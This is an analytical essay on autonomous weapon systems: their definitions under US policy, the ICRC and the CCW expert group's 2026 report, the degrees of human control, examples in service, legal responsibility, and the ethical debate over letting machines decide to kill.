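# Human control and responsibility over lethal force in autonomous weapon systems

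## What is an autonomous weapon, and where do people enter its decisions?

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Some are decades old, such as the radar-guided guns that warships use to shoot down incoming missiles. Others are newer, such as a drone that searches a stretch of front line for vehicles and dives on one. In each case, a person decides to switch the weapon on, but no one chooses the particular object it hits.

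States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. UN documents call autonomous weapons "lethal autonomous weapon systems" (LAWS). The treaty's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) adopted a report on LAWS in September 2026. In November the parties gave the group two more years to work on an instrument, but did not settle whether it will be legally binding. States disagree about whether a person must make the decision to kill, injure or destroy, and about who is responsible when a weapon does so unlawfully. Both questions depend on which decisions the machine takes over.

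### One attack, step by step

One way to destroy the radars that guide an enemy's anti-aircraft missiles is to find a radar first and then strike it. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by the international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026), describes how NATO does this. Political leaders approve the kinds of target that planners may consider. Analysts look for candidates and build a file on each, and other staff check the quality of the intelligence. Reviewers then ask whether the candidate is a lawful military objective and whether the rules of engagement allow the attack. Commanders rank the candidates that pass. Just before firing, the crew must confirm that the target in front of them is the one on the list. A person can say no at each of these steps. When a target turns up unexpectedly, the staff run the same checks faster, in a sequence that NATO calls find, fix, track, target,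 engage, exploit and assess.

If nobody knows where the radars are, the commander could use a loitering munition, a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. People can still set the mission, but they have to decide on a category of target rather than on individual radars. They determine that active enemy air-defence radars are military objectives, load a library of the signals such radars emit, set how closely a detected signal must match, and define the area and hours of the search. The stored features are the weapon's target profile. Once someone launches the munition, it can attack without further human involvement.

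Identification comes next, when the munition detects an emission and compares it with the library. Selection is the choice of this radar as the target, possibly over another that also matches, and engagement is the dive. A person can take part in these steps only if the designers provided a data link, the enemy has not jammed it, and there is time to use it. With a good link, the operator might approve each dive, or only watch and call one off. The last step is damage assessment. Because the munition has destroyed itself, someone has to find out by other means what it hit and decide whether to attack again.

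Sari rightly concludes that neither identification nor selection is fully automated, even in a weapon that everyone would call autonomous. People choose the category of target and the machine finds members of it, so the machine does not make up its own list of enemies. But a correct decision about the category does not guarantee a correct attack. As Sari points out in *Target Selection by Machines* (Lieber Institute, 2026), rocket launchers may all be lawful targets, but the object on the sensor may be an ice-cream van.

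### Three definitions and two awkward weapons

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense policy usually cited as Directive 3000.09, defines an AWS as a weapon that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A weapon that an operator can override still counts if it can also proceed without the operator. A semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, is intended to attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a particular model of tank.

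The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, describes autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* as weapons that apply force when what their sensors detect (heat, shape, speed, weight, sound) fits a generalised target profile. The user therefore cannot know in advance exactly what the weapon will strike, or when and where. The technology may be crude and need not include artificial intelligence (AI).

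Paragraph 25 of the GGE's 2026 report is the nearest thing to an agreed international wording. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, EJIL: Talk!, 2026) quotes the paragraph, which describes a LAWS as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The combination must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", both "in a way that results in loss of life" and "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The Chair called this a working characterization, and Türkiye stated for the record that it reads the paragraph as purely descriptive.

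Despite the word "lethal", the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), a draft from December of that year, does not exclude a weapon just because someone can use it merely to injure people or damage objects. The Chair maintained this position in September 2026, according to a machine-generated United Nations transcript of the session. The definition depends on what the system can do, and the group considered and rejected proposals to base it on the system's purpose or primary function. In a working paper before that session, the ICRC (2026) called the draft definition workable and warned states against narrowing it.

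Definitions of an autonomous weapon differ on whether land mines count. The ICRC considers a land mine an unsophisticated autonomous weapon because a sensor sets it off and the person who laid it does not know who will trigger it. The Pentagon's directive explicitly excludes mines. Sari reports that delegations in the GGE widely treat mines as outside the definition, partly because a separate CCW protocol already governs them. He also gives a conceptual reason, that a typical mine only reacts and does not choose among possible targets. This reasoning holds for a pressure plate but is less convincing for a mine whose sensors tell a tank from a truck, since that mine applies a target profile much as the loitering munition does.

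The other awkward case is a homing missile that locks on to its target after launch. All three definitions exclude it if the crew fires it at one particular ship. The Pentagon calls it semi-autonomous, provided crews use tactics that make it likely the seeker will find only the ship they chose. The ICRC does not regard locking on to a predefined target as the relevant kind of autonomy. Paragraph 25 excludes a weapon when the personnel planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack have determined the specific target or group. But if the crew fires the same missile into a wide area, set to attack any warship it detects, it works the same way as the loitering munition.

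Paragraph 25 tests what a weapon is capable of, but its exception depends on how the weapon is used, and the two are hard to reconcile. The Chair helps somewhat by explaining that a formation personnel have themselves identified is a specific group, while a class of objects within which the machine picks is not. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published by Just Security, raises a case that is hard to settle under the Pentagon's version of this distinction. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that its scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The question is whether the drones may hunt them one by one. Their commander chose a group, but the drones would now be looking for tanks in an area, which is hard to tell apart from hunting a class.

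### In, on and out of the loop

People often classify these weapons by the human's place in the decision "loop." With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot attack until a person has chosen or approved the target. With a human on the loop, it attacks by itself unless a supervisor stops it. With the human out of the loop, nobody can step in after activation, or nobody is watching. Just Security matches the first category roughly to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous weapons and the second to its operator-supervised autonomous weapons.

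The labels give the person's position, but not how many seconds the person has, what the screen shows, or whether refusing is a realistic option. Someone who confirms one machine-generated target after another, too fast to look into any of them, is in the loop. A commander who releases a weapon against a type of enemy submarine, for one hour, in a patch of sea that merchant ships avoid, is out of the loop but may well have a better idea of what the weapon will strike.

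The same hardware can also carry different labels. The US company Anduril markets its Altius drone, which can run a whole mission by itself, as having an operator on the loop. But its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator makes the final call on each target, as Just Security notes, which puts that person in the loop. Under a definition based on capability, it matters a good deal whether a software setting or only a standing order makes the drone wait for the operator, but an outsider usually cannot tell which.

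### Weapons already in service

Mines are the weapons furthest out of the loop. Once a mine is laid, no person decides when it detonates, supervises it or stops it, unless someone returns to remove it or has built in a timer or switch.

The Phalanx gun has been in service on warships since 1980, and more than twenty countries besides the United States have it. It searches for and detects targets, evaluates the threat, tracks, fires and checks whether it has killed the target, without operator input during the engagement. Its crew choose when to turn it on and can halt it, so it is a human-on-the-loop weapon. The United Kingdom told the GGE in 2018 that systems like Phalanx detect targets using parameters set by a controller, and do not both detect and select targets by their own reasoning. Phalanx is not autonomous by that reading, but it is by the Pentagon's definition, and the ICRC names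 close-in guns of this type as examples of autonomous weapons.

Patriot, the American ground-based air and missile defence system, covers two positions. In one mode its crew approve each launch, and in the automatic mode they supervise and can intervene. (Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003 with crews at their consoles, so the presence of a supervisor settles less than one would hope.)

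The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition from the early 1990s, is the clearest documented case of a weapon that searches for its own target. A crew can launch it into an area without knowing where any radar is. It circles, compares the signals it detects with a stored library, and dives on a match, aborting if the radar stops emitting. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Discussions Concerning Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), its manufacturer calls it fully autonomous, and it has reportedly been exported to Chile, China, India, South Korea and Turkey. Radar emissions are a narrow and fairly distinctive signature. The Israeli SPICE-250 bomb has a more ambitious mode, in which software learns what a type of target looks like and then looks for a match in camera images. It therefore uses visual features as a proxy for the facts that make an object a lawful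 target.

The most famous reported use of an autonomous weapon involves the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, but the evidence for it is among the weakest. A UN panel of experts reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used the drone against retreating fighters in 2020, and credited it with a "fire, forget and find" capability that needed no data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that it had operated fully autonomously. The manufacturer disputes this and maintains that an operator carries out the drone's precision strikes. Sari argues that the panel's account, even taken at face value, does not establish that the drone itself developed and validated targets. But a weapon can be an AWS without doing that, as long as it matches objects to a profile and attacks them. Whether a Kargu-2 did so in Libya is still an open question.

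Most of what people call autonomy in Ukraine is more limited. A pilot picks a target on a screen, and software steers the drone through the last stretch, where jamming often cuts the radio link. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian raid on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators selected the targets, and onboard software could correct the flight path after the signal dropped. Just Security says the software could also identify and prioritise targets, and therefore treats the raid as a borderline case. Such a drone falls outside all three definitions if a person chooses the specific aircraft and the drone only carries out the attack, but within them if the drone may switch to another aircraft that fits a profile.

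There is little public evidence for claims of full autonomy in the war in Ukraine. Ukrainian intelligence described the V2U, a loitering munition that Russia deployed in February 2025, as autonomous, and it can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator. However, Ukraine is a party to the war describing its enemy's weapon. The Congressional Research Service wrote that same month that US defence officials had not verified claims of LAWS use in the conflict. The evidence was not much clearer by November 2026, when the Turkish outlet Anews observed that public information does not always establish how far people took part in individual attacks. Wreckage can show that a drone carried a camera and a recognition program, but rarely whether a pilot had approved the target before the connection was lost.

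The ICRC is a better guide to general practice in 2026 than any single disputed strike. It finds that autonomous weapons are used mainly against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where civilians are absent, and nearly always under real-time human supervision. Mines are the major exception. It also finds that militaries are loosening these limits, with mobile, offensive weapons and a wider range of targets. Just Security found no report that the United States fields fully autonomous offensive weapons, and no official statement that it does not.

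### Software that recommends

A decision-support system is software that recommends targets or actions to a person, who then decides whether to attack. The Pentagon's Maven program detects and classifies objects in video and satellite images. Israel's Habsora (the Gospel) reportedly cross-checks sources, for instance to see whether a flagged telephone is at a given address, and suggests targets to analysts. Another system, Lavender, reportedly flags people. These systems don't fire weapons, and at least one human decision comes between their output and an attack, so the ICRC excludes such tools from its definition of AWS. The distinction also matters legally, because an AWS is itself a weapon and is subject to the rules on which weapons states may have.

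Networks make it harder to separate autonomous weapons from the systems that support them. Sari, for example, lists Anduril's Lattice among decision-support systems because it fuses sensor data into a picture for commanders, while Just Security describes the same platform coordinating Altius drones that can recognise and track targets. Paragraph 25 may add to the difficulty. Earlier drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components, meaning parts the weapon needs to work. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not qualify, because the battery can fire without it. The adopted phrase, "operating together", is looser, though the Chair told delegations that it means the same. Sari doubts this, and argues that a sensor or an analysis program might now count as part of an AWS simply because it can send data to one, and so might need the legal review that states must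 give new weapons.

### The rules on attack, and three kinds of responsibility

International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, applies to these weapons as it does to any other. Three of its duties come up repeatedly in debates about them.

Distinction means that forces may attack only combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and nobody may attack a soldier who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. Some objects, such as tanks and warships, are military by nature. Others change status depending on their use. A civilian truck is a lawful target while an army uses it to carry troops, but generally not afterwards.

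Proportionality prohibits an attack on a lawful target if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. There is no formula for comparing the two, and both can change within minutes as people come and go or as the battle moves.

The duty of precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do what is feasible to spare civilians. They must verify that the target is a military objective and choose weapons and tactics that reduce harm to civilians. When several targets would give a similar advantage, they must choose the one they can attack with the least danger to civilians.

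When an attack breaks these rules, "who is responsible?" can mean three things. For example, a loitering munition might destroy a civilian weather radar because an engineer put the wrong signal in its library.

Moral responsibility concerns whether someone can fairly be blamed. That depends, for example, on whether the engineer checked the data, whether the commander knew that civilian radars stood nearby, and whether either could have been expected to do better. It does not require a court ruling, and people can deserve blame for legal conduct.

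Criminal liability is narrower because a prosecutor has to prove that a particular person committed a defined crime with the required mental state (mens rea), such as intent or knowledge. Someone who makes an honest mistake about a signal will often lack that mental state. A commander may also be liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates, but only if a subordinate has committed one.

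A state is responsible when its armed forces breach international law, and it owes repair even if every person involved acted in good faith. Human Rights Watch points out that states are also obliged to prosecute individuals for serious violations of IHL. In the radar case, a tribunal could therefore find that the state broke the law and owes compensation, while prosecutors rightly charge nobody and the engineer still deserves some blame.

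## Why should a person make the decision to kill?

Most objections to autonomous weapons are about mistakes. A weapon might mistake a civilian truck for a military one, or fail to recognize that a soldier has surrendered. These objections weaken as the technology improves, and they do not apply to a weapon that makes fewer mistakes than soldiers do. In a 2013 report to the United Nations Human Rights Council, Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful killings, asked whether it would still be wrong to let autonomous weapons determine whom to kill if they could comply with IHL and saved lives on average. If so, Heyns thought, no level of technical competence could justify using them.

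Philosophers have tried to show that it is wrong to let a machine decide to kill by appealing to dignity, respect between enemies, the reasons for which people kill, and the human capacity for mercy. Their opponents reply that soldiers kill civilians out of fear and anger, and that civilians would also die if armies rejected machines that would kill fewer of them.

### Dignity

The philosopher Peter Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, gave the dignity argument its best-known form. It runs roughly like this:

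1. Killing a person is legitimate only if it is not arbitrary.
2. It is arbitrary unless a human being has considered whether this use of lethal force is justified.
3. A machine that matches sensor data to a target profile does not consider anything in the relevant sense.
4. So nobody may hand a machine the authority to start using lethal force.

Asaro defends the second premise by comparing killing in war to a court case. He understands due process as the right to question the rules and to appeal to another person's understanding of the case. A defendant judged by a program would not have that right, even if the program reached the correct verdict more often than judges do. He thinks killing in war is similar because its rules also need interpretation. Under ICRC guidance, for instance, a civilian is taking a direct part in the fighting if their act is likely to cause enough military harm,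 would cause it directly, and supports one side against the other. To apply these tests, someone has to understand what the civilian was doing and why.

Heyns was concerned with the killer as well as the victim. He argued that a person has to decide to kill and bear responsibility for each death, and that a machine has neither morality nor mortality. He later called the use of autonomous force in policing an "affront to human dignity", a phrase that the ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems a threat to human dignity* (2018) quotes. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) adds that the weapons' algorithms reduce people to data points. Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's weapons unit, made the same criticism in a November 2026 interview, which Head Topics' *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons* reproduces.

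Much ordinary warfare also seems to fail the second premise. An artillery crew shelling a trench considers the trench, not the people in it, and a mine kills whoever steps on it, possibly years after it was laid. If every death needs individual consideration, most lawful killing in war is arbitrary. Asaro avoids this conclusion by requiring a human decision about each use of force rather than each death, which permits the artillery barrage. The dispute is then about how much a single use of force may cover. A commander who releases an autonomous weapon against tanks, in a small area, for an hour, has also considered the place, the time and the kind of target. Opponents can accept that the objection applies to mines, as Heyns did when he counted the missing deliberation among the reasons for banning them, but few would accept that it applies to artillery.

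A person can also order a killing with as little consideration as a machine, as when an officer approves a list of names without reading it. Asaro concedes that a badly trained person confirming targets on a screen may be no better than an automaton. He denies that this lowers the standard, and he is right that bad practice doesn't excuse worse practice. Still, it means that protecting dignity depends on the quality of the consideration, which a person's presence does not guarantee. The complaint about data points has a similar problem, since an analyst who picks a target from telephone records also works with data points.

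Some philosophers think dignity is too vague a concept to support the case against autonomous weapons. Dieter Birnbacher argued in 2016 that people had inflated the concept, and that it makes little difference to the victim whether an autonomous weapon or a piloted bomber does the killing. In *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2018), Amanda Sharkey concluded that autonomous weapons offend against dignity in some senses of the word, but that other weapons and technologies do too. She advised opponents not to rely on dignity alone. Kahn's *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* (2022) describes the usual argument that these weapons violate dignity without meaningful human control, so using them is immoral, and they should therefore be illegal. Kahn leaves open whether, and under what conditions, an autonomous weapon could show basic respect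 for human dignity, which seems a better question than whether all of them violate it.

### Respect between enemies

Robert Sparrow, in *Robots and Respect* (2016), tries to specify what the victim is owed. He starts from Thomas Nagel's view that, even in war, whatever one person intentionally does to another must be aimed at him as a person. A soldier can meet this demand by recognising the enemy he shoots at as a combatant and by recognising a civilian's right to be left alone. Sparrow argues that killing in war is permissible only within such a relationship. When an autonomous weapon picks the target, no person decides whether the target should live or die, so he concludes that the relationship is missing and the killing is wrong, however accurate the weapon.

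Sparrow himself raises the best objection. An officer who launches a cruise missile at distant coordinates does not know whom she will kill, and when someone lays a mine, the victim has not even been determined yet. If these people can stand in the right relationship to their victims, so can an officer who launches an autonomous weapon, since on this view she is the killer and the robot is her tool.

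Sparrow therefore relies instead on what the choice of weapon expresses. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes no suffering, yet almost everyone regards it as a crime because it expresses contempt for the dead person's humanity. Convention partly determines which acts express contempt, and Sparrow argues that most people already feel that sending a robot to kill someone expresses it. In his view, this makes the practice disrespectful in fact and gives states a ground for prohibiting it.

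He admits that this case is weaker than critics would like, because conventions change. Many people once thought submarines were a dishonourable way to fight, but navies now use them without embarrassment. By the same reasoning, using robots would stop being disrespectful if soldiers got used to them. The analogy with corpses also makes the argument look stronger than it is, since an army gives up nothing by leaving the dead alone, while a convention against autonomous weapons would have to hold even where breaking it was expected to save lives.

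Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* (2020), try to ground the need for a human decision more firmly in a tacit contract among soldiers. They argue that by joining up, soldiers give up their right not to be attacked, but only to other human beings, who can understand what a life is worth. A combatant cannot pass this permission on to a machine. The proposal distinguishes robots from artillery, because a gunner is a party to the contract. It is less clear why anyone should accept these particular terms, since no soldier has negotiated them and a conscript might well want to exclude flamethrowers before robots.

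MacIntosh (2017) argues that, apart from the limits of current technology, deploying a robot is ethically not very different from deploying a soldier who is more or less well armed, obedient or morally discerning. Both are agents whom the commander does not directly control, and law and morality have long dealt with such agents. The comparison is incomplete, however, because a soldier can answer for what he does and a robot cannot, regardless of what that implies about who else must answer.

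### Acting for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser published two further arguments in 2015. The legal scholar John Danaher reconstructs one of them in *Should we stop killer robots* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2015). According to this argument, machines cannot exercise moral judgement because people cannot reduce it to rules. However subtle the rules are, applying them mechanically will be plainly wrong in some cases.

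Danaher doubts the first step because machine-learning systems infer patterns from examples, so a programmer need not write out the principles. His objection has grown stronger since, as current AI systems can discuss hard moral cases in detail although nobody has reduced morality to a set of rules for them. Opponents can no longer rule out moral judgement in these systems by pointing to how programmers write code, though the ability to discuss moral cases doesn't prove that the systems have it.

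The other argument does not depend on the state of the technology. It allows that a machine might choose exactly the targets that a conscientious soldier would choose:

1. Anyone who decides to kill in war must do so for the right reasons.
2. A machine does not act for reasons at all.
3. So there is something wrong with letting a machine decide to kill, even when it chooses a lawful target.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser support the first premise with two imaginary soldiers. One is a racist who obeys every rule and kills only enemy combatants, but kills them because he hates their race. The other is a sociopath who obeys the same rules without understanding why they matter. Most people would object to an army that recruited such men on purpose, even though neither breaks a rule. The philosophers argue that an autonomous weapon resembles the sociopath.

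One can reply that a shell has no reasons either, and doesn't need any, because the gunner has them. They answer that an autonomous weapon, unlike a shell, chooses its victim. Oddly, this means their objection applies to a mine that can tell soldiers from children but not to a simple pressure mine. They accept this consequence, and add that the discriminating mine might still be the better weapon overall, because other considerations can outweigh acting for the right reasons. Their argument therefore gives a reason against using autonomous weapons but does not justify an absolute ban.

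Others find the argument weaker. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, calls it unsound, and *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* emphasizes the value of the lives that such weapons might save. Motives also matter little under the law of war. A soldier who kills a lawful target out of hatred commits no crime by doing so. People may reasonably want soldiers with better motives, but that does not by itself establish a duty to use human soldiers when a machine would do less harm.

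### Mercy and refusal

The law often permits killing that a decent person might forgo. While fighting in the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell had a clear shot at an enemy soldier running along a trench holding up his trousers, but did not fire. At My Lai in 1968, the American pilot Hugh Thompson landed his helicopter between US troops and Vietnamese villagers they were about to kill, and got some of the villagers out. Heyns had such possibilities in mind when he wrote that soldiers can be depraved but can also show grace and compassion. He feared that machines built to meet the law's minimum requirements would never show more restraint than the law demands.

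The argument, then, is that whenever a decision to kill is made, someone should be able to spare a person whom the rules allow them to kill, and to refuse an order that the rules forbid. Only people can do these things, so people should make the decision. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, took a related view in 2019. According to Human Rights Watch, the committee advised states not to develop autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" unless they can show that using them respects the right to life.

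Mercy is an unreliable protection, though. American soldiers had already killed hundreds of people at My Lai when Thompson landed. The same capacity for emotion that led Orwell to hold his fire also leads soldiers to take revenge, and people probably find it easier to pity an enemy who looks like them. An artillery crew has no chance to show mercy. Engineers could also build more restraint into an autonomous weapon than the law requires, for example by making it hold fire on anyone who is lying down. Heyns himself noted that robots do not rape, and that they do not torture unless someone programs them to.

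A soldier's ability to refuse an order is harder to replace. A programmer can write a rule against firing on civilians, but the government that owns the weapon can have the rule removed. A ruler who wants to shoot demonstrators needs soldiers or police who are willing to do it, and some may refuse. Heyns quotes the observation that robots do not question their commanders or stage coups. This argument is about political power, so a lower error rate does not answer it. It also supports a different requirement from the other arguments, because a single loyal officer approving every strike would satisfy Asaro but would hardly restrain a tyrant.

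### The humanitarian case for autonomy

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, is the best-known defender of the opposite view. In his contribution to Communications of the ACM's *The Case for Banning Killer Robots*, he says that he is not in favour of lethal weapons of any sort, and that he finds the present level of civilian casualties utterly unacceptable. If people go on fighting wars, he thinks scientists ought to use technology to protect those who are not fighting. His argument has more steps than its critics sometimes allow:

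1. Soldiers often violate the law of war.
2. They do so partly out of fear, anger, vengefulness and confusion.
3. A machine has none of these states and need not protect itself, so it can take risks to make sure of a target before it fires.
4. With good sensors and fast processing, it could therefore obey the law better than the average soldier in some kinds of mission.
5. Armies should fight in the way that harms the fewest innocent people.
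6. So researchers should develop such machines, and armies should use them in those missions once they outperform soldiers.

Arkin's design includes an "ethical governor", which checks each proposed attack against prohibitions taken from IHL and the rules of engagement, and blocks the attack if it breaks one. Heyns called for a moratorium but acknowledged other possible benefits. A robot might disarm or immobilise someone whom a soldier would have shot, and it could leave a digital record for investigators.

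Arkin bases his first premise mainly on a survey of American troops in Iraq, published by the US Army Surgeon General's office in 2006. *In defense of virtuous autonomous systems* calls the admitted and unreported war crimes in the survey staggering. About one in ten soldiers and Marines said they had mistreated noncombatants by hitting them or needlessly damaging their property. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the Marines agreed that troops should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect. About 55% of the soldiers and 40% of the Marines said they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant.

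These are good grounds for a low opinion of human conduct in war, but they support the argument less than they first appear to. The troops reported attitudes and rough treatment, much of which happens in searches and at checkpoints, but not how often they picked the wrong target. Choosing targets is the task that an autonomous weapon would take over.

Bradley Strawser, one of the three philosophers behind the right-reasons argument, had earlier argued for sending machines to spare soldiers unnecessary risk. Under his principle of unnecessary risk, a commander should not expose soldiers to lethal danger that does nothing for a just mission. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) explains that this principle justifies weapons that remove soldiers further from harm. Strawser applied it to remotely piloted drones, but it extends naturally to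 autonomous weapons. Heyns was worried because he expected the risk to shift to the other side's fighters and civilians.

Some governments have made the humanitarian claim too. In 2018 the United States gave the GGE a paper on how autonomy might help civilians, for example through self-deactivating munitions or better information about where civilians are. Russia told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that it sees large advantages in these weapons for reducing harm under IHL, and no convincing argument for new restrictions. The automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, contains no example or figure to support this. Austria, speaking soon afterwards, insisted that humans must always remain in control.

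### Replies to Arkin

Sparrow's main reply is that telling lawful from unlawful targets depends on context. A man may carry a rifle as a matter of honour, and children climb on old tanks in playgrounds. A badly wounded soldier can look just like one lying in ambush. Arkin suggests letting a person monitor the machine's reasoning and step in, and others would have the machine refer uncertain cases to a person. But Sparrow answers that knowing when one's moral judgement is unreliable takes as much judgement as the original question did. He concedes that machines might identify submarines, aircraft or tanks in a closed-off area more reliably than people. Computer vision has improved greatly since he wrote, so understanding what a man with a rifle is doing is now harder than recognising the rifle.

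He also rejects the average soldier as a standard. An army cannot excuse negligently killing two civilians for every ten combatants by pointing out that other armies kill three. That is true of negligence, but some civilians die in lawful and careful attacks, and comparing death rates seems proper in those cases. A commander with two lawful weapons should prefer the one that will probably kill fewer civilians.

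Asaro's reply is more damaging. If software can tell civilians from combatants better than any soldier, an army can use it to advise soldiers, though how well people use such advice is a separate question. Remote control already takes the operator out of danger, which removes much of the fear. The benefits in Arkin's third and fourth steps therefore do not require autonomy, except where there is no time to consult a person or no working link to one, and those are the situations for which armed forces most want it. An autonomous weapon should be compared with a calm operator who has the same sensors and software, not with a frightened infantryman in Iraq in 2006.

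Heyns argued that if a public would not support sending troops, the real alternative to an unmanned attack may be no attack. Weapons that kill fewer civilians per strike could then kill more civilians in total, by making it easier to start and continue a war.

### What would test the claim

Nobody has the data to settle this. The Brussels Times' *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons* reported in August 2026 that experts knew of no confirmed case in which a fully autonomous weapon had directly targeted people, so there are no confirmed results to study.

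A useful study would compare ordinary troops, remote operators with good software, and autonomous weapons on the same kind of mission, in similar surroundings. For each group, investigators would need to know how many attacks took place, how many hit unlawful targets, how many civilians died for each military target destroyed, and how often the group held fire for someone who was surrendering or wounded. They would need access to the weapons' logs and to the places struck, which armies seldom grant to outsiders. The study would also have to run long enough for the enemy to adapt, because a recognition system that works well in its first month may fail once people learn to fool it.

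Armed forces have used autonomous weapons mostly in places with few civilians, so a low civilian toll there would be weak evidence of how the weapons would perform in a city. The 2006 survey provides some of the data on human soldiers needed for a comparison, but no equivalent data yet exist for autonomous weapons. Arkin's claim is a forecast, as are most predictions that such weapons would slaughter civilians.

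### Would better average results defeat the dignity argument?

Danaher offers a thought experiment with invented numbers. A soldier has sound moral judgement but is slow and fallible in finding targets, and picks a wrong one 20% of the time. A machine with no moral judgement does so 5% of the time. In 1,000 attacks, the soldier would hit 200 wrong targets and the machine 50.

Asaro and Heyns would still choose the soldier. Asaro separates the empirical question of whether a machine can make these decisions well from the moral question of whether it should make them. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons Put Human Dignity First* argues for putting dignity first among the many arguments for a ban. One attraction of the dignity argument is that better technology does not weaken it. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser would let a large enough difference between soldier and machine outweigh their objection.

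It is hard to side with Asaro and Heyns here, because anyone who treats the dignity argument as absolute has to accept 150 additional wrongful attacks to keep the decisions human. The victims of those attacks have dignity too, and they would surely choose the machine. Sparrow discusses a similar claim, that civilians in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes to operations by the Pakistani army, and replies that a choice between two threats is not real consent. He may be right, but if one of the threats is unavoidable, the civilians' preference is still a good reason to choose the lesser one.

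The dignity argument still matters, however, because it also concerns the soldiers whom the weapon correctly identifies and kills, while better averages mainly benefit civilians. In a forest with no civilians, there may be no benefit to weigh against dignity. And if Asaro is right about software as an adviser, insisting on a human decision gives up only the difference in performance between an autonomous weapon and a well-equipped person, which may be small. So better average results would defeat dignity as an absolute bar, but it would remain a reason to keep a person in the decision wherever doing so leads to few additional deaths.

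### The Martens clause and public opinion

Opponents of autonomous weapons also look for a legal basis for turning moral feeling into a ban, and they usually cite the Martens clause. Fyodor Martens, a Russian diplomat, proposed it at the Hague peace conference of 1899, and later treaties repeat it. Under the clause, in cases that treaties do not cover, civilians and combatants remain protected by principles derived from custom, "from the principles of humanity and from the dictates of public conscience".

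Lawyers disagree about how much the Martens Clause restricts. Heyns read it as prohibiting weapons that run counter to the public conscience. The military lawyer Michael Schmitt, answering Human Rights Watch in 2013, treated it as a failsafe for gaps in the law, and argued that existing rules on weapons and attacks leave few gaps. Schmitt's reading fits the history better. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice praised the clause as a way of coping with new military technology, but did not derive a complete ban on nuclear weapons from it, even though they horrified much of the world. The clause does mean that a weapon is not lawful merely because no treaty forbids it.

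If public conscience matters, public opinion is at least relevant. In January 2019, Reuters' *Red Cross sounds alarm over use of 'killer robots' in future wars* reported an Ipsos survey of 18,795 people in 26 countries, in which six in ten opposed the development of fully autonomous lethal weapons. Ipsos repeated the survey in 28 countries at the end of 2020 and found that 62% opposed their use. Human Rights Watch and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which want a ban, published the earlier results and commissioned the later poll. Both polls also predate the full-scale war in Ukraine, which made attack drones a familiar sight, so they are weak evidence of what people think in 2026.

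Opposition also seems to depend on how surveys frame the question. In survey experiments with Americans, published in 2016, the political scientist Michael Horowitz found that support for autonomous weapons rose when respondents heard that other countries were developing them or that they would protect US troops. This is a problem for appeals to the Martens clause, because a dictate of public conscience ought to be firmer than an opinion that shifts with the framing. It is also a problem for Sparrow's argument from respect, which relies on the same public revulsion.

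Governments' positions are also some evidence of public conscience. Infobae's *El CICR reclama un tratado internacional sobre armas autónomas* (2026) reports that when the ICRC renewed its demand for a treaty, it cited the 163 countries that backed a UN committee resolution that October.

### The ICRC and the Holy See

The ICRC's position is narrower than the slogan that machines must not decide who lives and who dies. Its legal director, Cordula Droege, said in November 2026 that it does not want to ban all autonomous weapons, and placed the moral limit at machines that target human beings, according to Qubit's *A Vöröskereszt szerint mielőbb szabályozni kell az autonóm fegyverek használatát* (2026). The organisation's view has hardened since January 2019, when its director-general, Yves Daccord, told Reuters that "we should not go for banning". By 2021 it wanted some prohibitions, and its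 *Autonomous weapons* (2021) called the ethical concerns especially acute when such weapons target people directly. In August 2026 its president and the UN secretary-general jointly warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). On 3 December, *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on the ICRC's law and policy blog, urged a specific ban on anti-personnel systems.

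Drawing the line at autonomous weapons that target people, rather than objects, fits the moral arguments, since none of them implies that a missile is owed respect. But the line is less clear than it seems, because a weapon that targets tanks or warships also kills their crews without anyone considering them individually. The ICRC could answer that such a weapon sorts vehicles rather than human bodies, and that a tank is military by nature in a way that no human shape is. This addresses the concern about distinguishing military targets from civilians better than it addresses the concern about dignity.

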